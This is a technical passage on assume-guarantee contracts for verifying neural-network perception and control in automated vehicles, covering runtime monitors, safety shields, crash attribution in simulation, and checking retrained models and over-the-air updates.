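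With *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.01, this gives about 34,500. They used 40,000, and the range contained 92.4 per cent of them. All 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 under the excluded conditions failed. Some exclusions were surprising. Glare hid the runway from the network when ambient light was nearly normal and the sun was at certain angles, but the same angles helped in dimmer light.

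The proof shows that the aircraft stays in its corridor if every estimate is within the range, but about 8 per cent of the samples were outside it. The 2025 method has the same gap, because its definition requires the range to contain every estimate, while its learning step ensures only that the range contains a chosen share of them. The safe landings suggest that a few estimates outside the range need not cause a failure, but 30 landings are too few to show that failures are rare.

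The formula also assumes that future images come from the same distribution as the samples. A runway with unfamiliar markings would break this assumption, even in permitted light. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) criticises such guarantees for relying on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a single known distribution. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) says that the assumptions are often unstated. Yun and Azizan (2026), in *ATOM-CBF*, instead propose a controller that adapts when measurements differ from the training data.

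### The weakest condition on a network's output

A contract learned from one network's errors may exclude other harmless errors. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence of outputs that keeps the system safe. In the lane example, |*x* − *e*| ≤ 0.8 is the weakest condition, while |*e*| ≤ 0.3 is stricter.

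The method needs no images. It combines a model of the controller with a model of the vehicle, allows the network to output anything, and then removes every sequence of outputs that could lead to an unsafe state, leaving the remaining sequences as the assumption about the network's outputs.

The researchers applied it to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway with the help of a network called TaxiNet. The aircraft has to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. They divided position and heading into three ranges each, which gives nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine are acceptable:

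- in the centre, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead
- on the right, pointing right.

Only the last is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, which is what matters. Developers can test or train a network against this looser requirement. The method also handled 303 possible outputs in 82 seconds.

The proof covers any network that meets the assumption, even on unseen images, but it does not show that TaxiNet meets the assumption. Using error rates from 11,108 images, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how likely TaxiNet was to violate the assumption as the aircraft kept taxiing. The probability approached 100 per cent for two versions of the network, though more slowly for the more accurate one.

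The result also depends on the aircraft model, which includes no disturbances. In the model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line pointing straight ahead stays there as long as the controller commands it to go straight. A crosswind might push a real aircraft off the taxiway even while the network's outputs still met the assumption.

### Robustness contracts

Engineers can also prove properties of the network itself. *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) introduced contracts that limit how much a network's output may change when its input changes slightly. In an example from a project summary, *High Assurance Design of Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, a solver searches for two inputs that differ by at most 0.3 but receive different labels. If they exist, the solver returns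 an image that violates the contract.

For a complete vehicle, the approach combines a proven limit on the error with a proof that bounded errors cause only bounded deviations. In the lane example, the deviation is bounded because the offset eventually settles to within about |*e*| + 0.2 metres. The proof about the network, like the safe regions of the drone network, does not cover unseen images outside the specified range. A network can also give the same wrong answer for all similar images.

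### From detection errors to the probability of stopping

A limit on measurement error in metres does not help when a detector misses a pedestrian entirely. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis based on work by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, starts instead from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector reports each class of object for each true class. A car must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting, and must not stop otherwise.

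The method combines the matrix with the controller to form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. A standard tool then calculates the probability that the car meets the requirement. Suppose a car has to detect a pedestrian in three consecutive time steps to stop in the right place. If it detects her 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds with a probability of 0.9³, or 73 per cent. (This example is invented.)

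The researchers took their matrices from a lidar-based detector and nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. The detector found 14,884 of 23,500 pedestrians, or 63 per cent. But a car that has to stop for a group does not need to detect every person in it, so they compared three ways of counting:

- **By object:** every missed pedestrian counts as an error. This gave low probabilities of stopping correctly.
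- **By distance:** at each distance, the detector only has to report that some pedestrian is there. This gave higher probabilities, but a pedestrian behind the car can make up for a missed one in front.
- **By distance and direction:** the same question applies separately to patches about as wide as a car. The results were in between.

A detector that reports pedestrians more readily misses fewer of them but causes more unnecessary stops. The detector's best setting therefore depends on the requirement and the controller.

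The probability follows mathematically from the matrix and the model, but the matrix comes from tests. The method assumes that unseen scenes produce errors at the same rates as the tests and that errors in successive time steps are independent, although real misses tend to persist. It also assumes that objects stand still and that the car has their exact positions. On the other hand, the modelled car keeps no record of pedestrians it has already detected, and such a record would make a single miss less serious. The resulting probabilities were far below the 99.9999 per cent or more that such applications often require.

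Engineers can also reverse the calculation, which is how Pacti arrived at the minimum detection rate for a crosswalk. For a detection rate *r*, the controller stops correctly with a probability of at least 1.58*r* − 0.622. The contract for the whole car requires 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*) at a distance *d*. Setting the two equal gives

*r* = (0.99(1 − 0.1*d*) + 0.622) / 1.58,

which comes to 71 per cent at a distance of 5. The controller's formula is a line that the researchers fitted below sampled results, so it could be too optimistic for cases they did not sample. At a distance of 10, the contract requires a probability of zero. The detector still has to find 60 per cent of pedestrians there, but only because the fitted line does not apply to lower rates.

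## Checking contracts on the road and after an update

A perception contract can require a network's error to stay within 0.3 metres, and a tester with a precise positioning system can check that limit. A car in traffic usually has only the network's estimate, so it cannot calculate the error. A monitor, a program that checks contract conditions while the vehicle is running, therefore has to rely on indirect evidence.

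### What a monitor can measure

| Condition | Check on the road | Failure that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible output | The estimated offset from the lane centre does not jump by 2 metres in a tenth of a second. | An estimate that is always wrong by the same amount |
| Timing | An object list arrives within 1006 ms of valid data. | A punctual list that omits a pedestrian |
| Agreement between sensors | The camera and the lidar report similar distances. | The same error in both |

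Comparing two networks' estimates of the offset can sometimes prove a violation. If the estimates differ by more than 0.6 metres, at least one is wrong by more than 0.3 metres. The monitor cannot identify which one, and a smaller difference does not show that either is right.

A wrong answer can also be internally consistent. *Schlussbericht* (Klöss, Bohara and colleagues, 2025), the final report of the German research project AutoDevSafeOps, describes a network that first determines a traffic sign's features, such as colour and shape, and then derives the sign from them. The network mistook a warning of ice or snow for a "keep right" sign. It got seven features wrong, but they were consistent with each other and described a round blue sign with an arrow. In another case, the network recognised the sign correctly but gave it a nonexistent red border. A monitor that compared the features with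 the sign would have accepted the wrong answer and rejected the right one.

A runtime monitor has even less to check in a system trained end to end. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge, because simple quantities such as positions are often unavailable.

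The wording of a guarantee also matters, because a monitor has data only up to the present. It can report a violation only once no later event could fulfil the guarantee. If an airbag must inflate "at some point" after a collision, the monitor can never report a violation, but if the limit is 5 milliseconds, it can report one when the airbag hasn't inflated by then.

### Failed assumptions and broken guarantees

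Suppose a pedestrian detector's contract assumes visibility of at least 100 metres, and fog reduces it to 60. The detector may still find everyone, but the contract no longer guarantees that it will. The car must either stop or switch to a behaviour whose contract has weaker assumptions, such as driving more slowly. If the detector misses a pedestrian in clear weather, it has broken its guarantee even though the assumption holds. The car then needs another component to take over, and the developers need to find the defect.

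Engineers need a separate monitor for the assumptions, because a single monitor for the whole contract would not detect the fog. Under the usual definition, which the simulation framework *ScenicProver* (2025) uses, a run satisfies a contract if the assumptions imply the guarantee, and this implication is automatically true when the assumptions fail. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), built for software agents based on language models, reports a failed assumption, a violated guarantee, or neither so far. In AutoDevSafeOps, a component called the ODD handler (for "operational design domain", the conditions in which a function may operate) switches driving functions on or off as conditions change.

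In both cases, the car has to respond within the fault tolerant time interval. Suppose a monitor receives ten images a second and, to avoid false alarms, reacts only after three implausible ones in a row. It needs up to 0.3 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.1. At 72 km/h, the car travels 8 metres in that time, which the safety distance has to include. The car may have more time when fog builds up slowly, but not when it meets glare at the end of a tunnel.

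### Which component failed before a crash

In a simulator, a monitor can also compare perception with the true scene. In 2024, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used this to trace crashes to components in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*. They used OCRA, which their institute, FBK, develops, to prove that their component contracts were sufficient for the contract of the whole system. They then monitored the contracts in the driving simulator CARLA, where InterFuser, an existing AI driving agent, drove along a three-lane highway with two other cars. They simulated 144 traffic situations in two kinds of weather each, for a total of 288 runs.

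| Part | Guarantee | Runs with a violation | Violated just before a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The car does not hit a car in front. | 62 | 62 |
| Driving agent | It brakes if the true gap is at most the braking distance plus 1 metre. | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | Its estimates of the other cars' positions are accurate to within set limits, including 2 metres along the road. | 169 | 58 |
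| Control | It brakes if the estimated gap is too short. | 127 | 52 |

"Just before a crash" means the unbroken period of danger that led up to it. In 51 of the 62 crashes, both perception and control violated their contracts in that period. In 5, the agent failed to brake because of perception alone, and in 1 because of control alone. In another 2, perception violated its contract but the agent braked as required. In the remaining 3, neither the agent nor its parts violated a contract. Another car hit the agent's car while changing lanes and dragged it along, and the simulation wrongly counted this as a frontal crash.

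To find out why control failed, Goyal and colleagues split it into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely drive, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. Among the 52 crashes with a control violation, both parts failed in 41, only the planner in 8, and only the decision component in 3. The planner calculated a wrong distance when perception detected the cars ahead but with the wrong sideways position or orientation, particularly when another car was only partly in the lane. The decision component sometimes failed to brake even though the planner's distance indicated danger.

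Most violations did not lead to a crash. A car that stopped whenever perception violated its contract would have stopped in 169 of the 288 runs. Even a brief violation counts, and each run lasted at least 30 seconds, so a monitor on the road would need a way to ignore harmless violations.

The monitor would also have been too late in many cases. Only one crash had a moment in its final period of danger when the gap was still longer than the braking distance. In nearly all the others, the car must have gone from "not in danger" to "too close to stop" between two measurements, which the contract for the environment rules out. Goyal and colleagues attribute the violations of that contract to the other cars, which cut in too closely or hit the agent's car from behind, but the definitions may also contribute. A car counts as "ahead" only within 20 metres, the range of InterFuser's perception.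 With the assumed braking of 4.6 metres per second squared, a car travelling faster than 49 km/h needs more than 20 metres to stop, so a stationary car would be too close as soon as it counted as ahead. However, the definition of "too close" treats every car in front as stationary, so braking could still have prevented some of these crashes.

A car on a real road has no access to the true positions, so it could not check the perception contract in this form. The control contract needs only estimates in principle, but the simulator version uses the true distance to select which estimates count, so engineers would have to rewrite it before a car could use it. Even then, checking it would not reveal the crashes in which only perception failed.

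### Correcting perception during a drive

The correction by Miao and colleagues can run during a drive because it works back from the estimate to the true states that could have produced it. To find these states, the researchers trained a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. The network's weights are random, so repeated queries with the same estimate give slightly different answers, which together form a set of possible true states.

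If the perception system reports a gap of 30 metres and the network returns candidates from 24 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 24 metres. Using the shortest candidate gap made 33 of the 45 unsafe cruise control scenarios (73 per cent) safe, and the drives took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

In the other 12 scenarios, the candidates did not always include the true state. If the true gap in the example were 20 metres, acting on 24 metres would not be cautious enough. Of the 12 failures, 9 involved one of the three steering methods, 3 involved another and none involved the third, so a wrong set of candidates is more dangerous with some controllers than with others.

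The method also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in every less risky one. This is plausible for the gap, since braking hard enough for a 24-metre gap is also enough for a 30-metre one. It is harder to justify for steering, because if the candidates include positions near both edges of the lane, steering away from the left edge could push the car over the right one. Miao and colleagues chose their measure of risk by trial and error to meet this condition, so the safety theorem depends on that measure as well as on the candidates.

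### A simple component that limits a learned one

Another common design places a simple, verified component between a learned controller and the vehicle. The learned controller proposes a command, and the simple component passes it on, changes it or replaces it with a safe one. Engineers call this a safety shield or, if the simple component takes over completely, a Simplex architecture. Its contract might look like this:

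- **Assumptions:** The measured distance to every obstacle is correct, and the brakes achieve at least 5 metres per second squared.
- **Guarantee:** Whatever the learned controller proposes, the car can always stop before the nearest obstacle.

The contract requires nothing of the learned controller, so the proof holds even if the controller is a huge network or is retrained. But the proof doesn't protect against bad perception, only against bad decisions. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A stationary truck is 45 metres ahead, but perception reports 70. The learned controller proposes holding that speed for another second. The simple component calculates that 50 metres will remain and approves, although the car will actually be 25 metres from the truck, less than it needs to stop. The component has still satisfied its contract, because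 the contract's assumption about the distance was false.

If both components use the same perception, the fallback gives no protection against a missed obstacle, the same problem as with two steering sensors on one power supply. For ASIL decomposition, the shared perception would need the integrity level from before the decomposition. A separate distance sensor for the simple component would help only with obstacles that the sensor can detect. Alternatively, the simple component could use the worst candidate state from a correction like the one by Miao and colleagues, as long as the candidates include the true state.

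The assumption about the brakes can also become false. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, simulated a small vehicle that a learned controller steers past ten obstacles. The shield calculates the braking distance as

*m* *v*² / (2*F*),

where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed towards the obstacle and *F* the maximum braking force. The researchers then changed the vehicle. Increasing the mass from 1 to 1.6 makes the braking distance 60 per cent longer, and reducing the force from 2 to 0.5 makes it four times as long. With the old values in the shield, the vehicle collided with obstacles, mainly when its mass was high or its brakes were weak.

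Updating the shield's values eliminated the collisions without retraining. The shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the learned controller had little effect in most cases, which Stolz and colleagues partly attribute to the vehicle's simplicity. The method requires knowing the new values. Engineers can take them from the updated vehicle models after a redesign, but the car would have to measure them if its brakes were worn or its load was heavy.

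### Trying out a retrained model without giving it control

Learned components change more often than brakes. In the AutoDevSafeOps project, a model for recognising traffic signs performed almost 40 per cent worse on simulated images with conditions unlike those in its training data. Further training on such images raised its accuracy above 90 per cent. But according to *Transfer Assurance*, current practice would then require a full reassessment and a new safety case, because even small changes in the data can affect a model unpredictably.

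Developers can gather some of the evidence in shadow mode, in which the new model receives real inputs but does not control the car. *Continuous Safety Assessment of Updated Supervised Learning Models in Shadow Mode* (Guissouma, Zink and Sax, 2023) addresses how to assess the safety of updated models this way. Engineers could check the new model against a safety contract during the trial and leave the old model in control if the new one violates the contract.

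A shadow trial does not test the new model in the situations that its own errors would cause. In the lane example from the derivation of perception contracts, the car must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre, and the exact condition on the error *e* at an offset *x* is |*x* − *e*| ≤ 0.8. Suppose the new model's estimate is always 0.4 metres too far to the right. During the trial, the old model keeps the car within 0.2 metres of the centre, so |*x* − *e*| is at most 0.6 and the new model meets the condition.

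Once the new model is in control, a steady crosswind pushes the car 0.1 metres to the left at each step. The car starts at the centre, but its offset grows to 0.30, then 0.45, then 0.525 metres, which is outside the permitted range. The stricter condition |*e*| ≤ 0.3 would have revealed the problem at the first image of the trial. For shadow trials, a limit that does not depend on the car's position can therefore be more useful than the exact condition.

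Checking either condition requires the true offset. If the car has only the old model's estimate for comparison, a difference of 0.4 metres does not show which model is wrong. The new model may differ because it corrects an old error. Developers can avoid this problem by running both versions in a simulator, as Klöss and colleagues propose, and comparing their decisions and response times in identical situations. The results then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

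### Releasing an update and going back

Before an update reaches a car, engineers can check whether the new component's contract is compatible with the rest of the software. DLR's *Modular online update and upgrades for safety-criticality systems* describes a system in which a server tests contracts for timing and computing resources. The server sends the update only if the tests succeed, and otherwise returns diagnostic data to the developers. These checks can show that a new pedestrian detector is fast enough and fits into memory, but not that it finds pedestrians.

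Automation matters because a fleet can contain more combinations of software than anyone could analyse by hand, as *Safety Analysis of Over-the-air Updates for CPS* points out. Just ten components with two versions each give 1,024 combinations.

The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International recommends releasing safety-relevant updates in stages and deciding in advance what would trigger a return to the previous software. That return also needs a contract check, because if a new tracking program arrived with the new detector, restoring only the old detector would leave it running with the new tracking program, a combination that may be untested.

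After release, manufacturers can use data from the fleet to check whether the assumptions hold. Klöss and colleagues note that ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents in the field, and ISO 21448 requires them to define a monitoring process before release. They propose linking claims in the safety case to measurable indicators with thresholds. For the highway contracts in CARLA, an indicator could be how often other cars cut in closer than the braking distance. If this happens more often than the safety case assumes, the claim is no longer valid, even if no car has crashed.

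Manufacturers do not yet routinely check contracts for automated driving on the road or after an update. *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, April 2026) describes safety assessment during use as still conceptual rather than operational.
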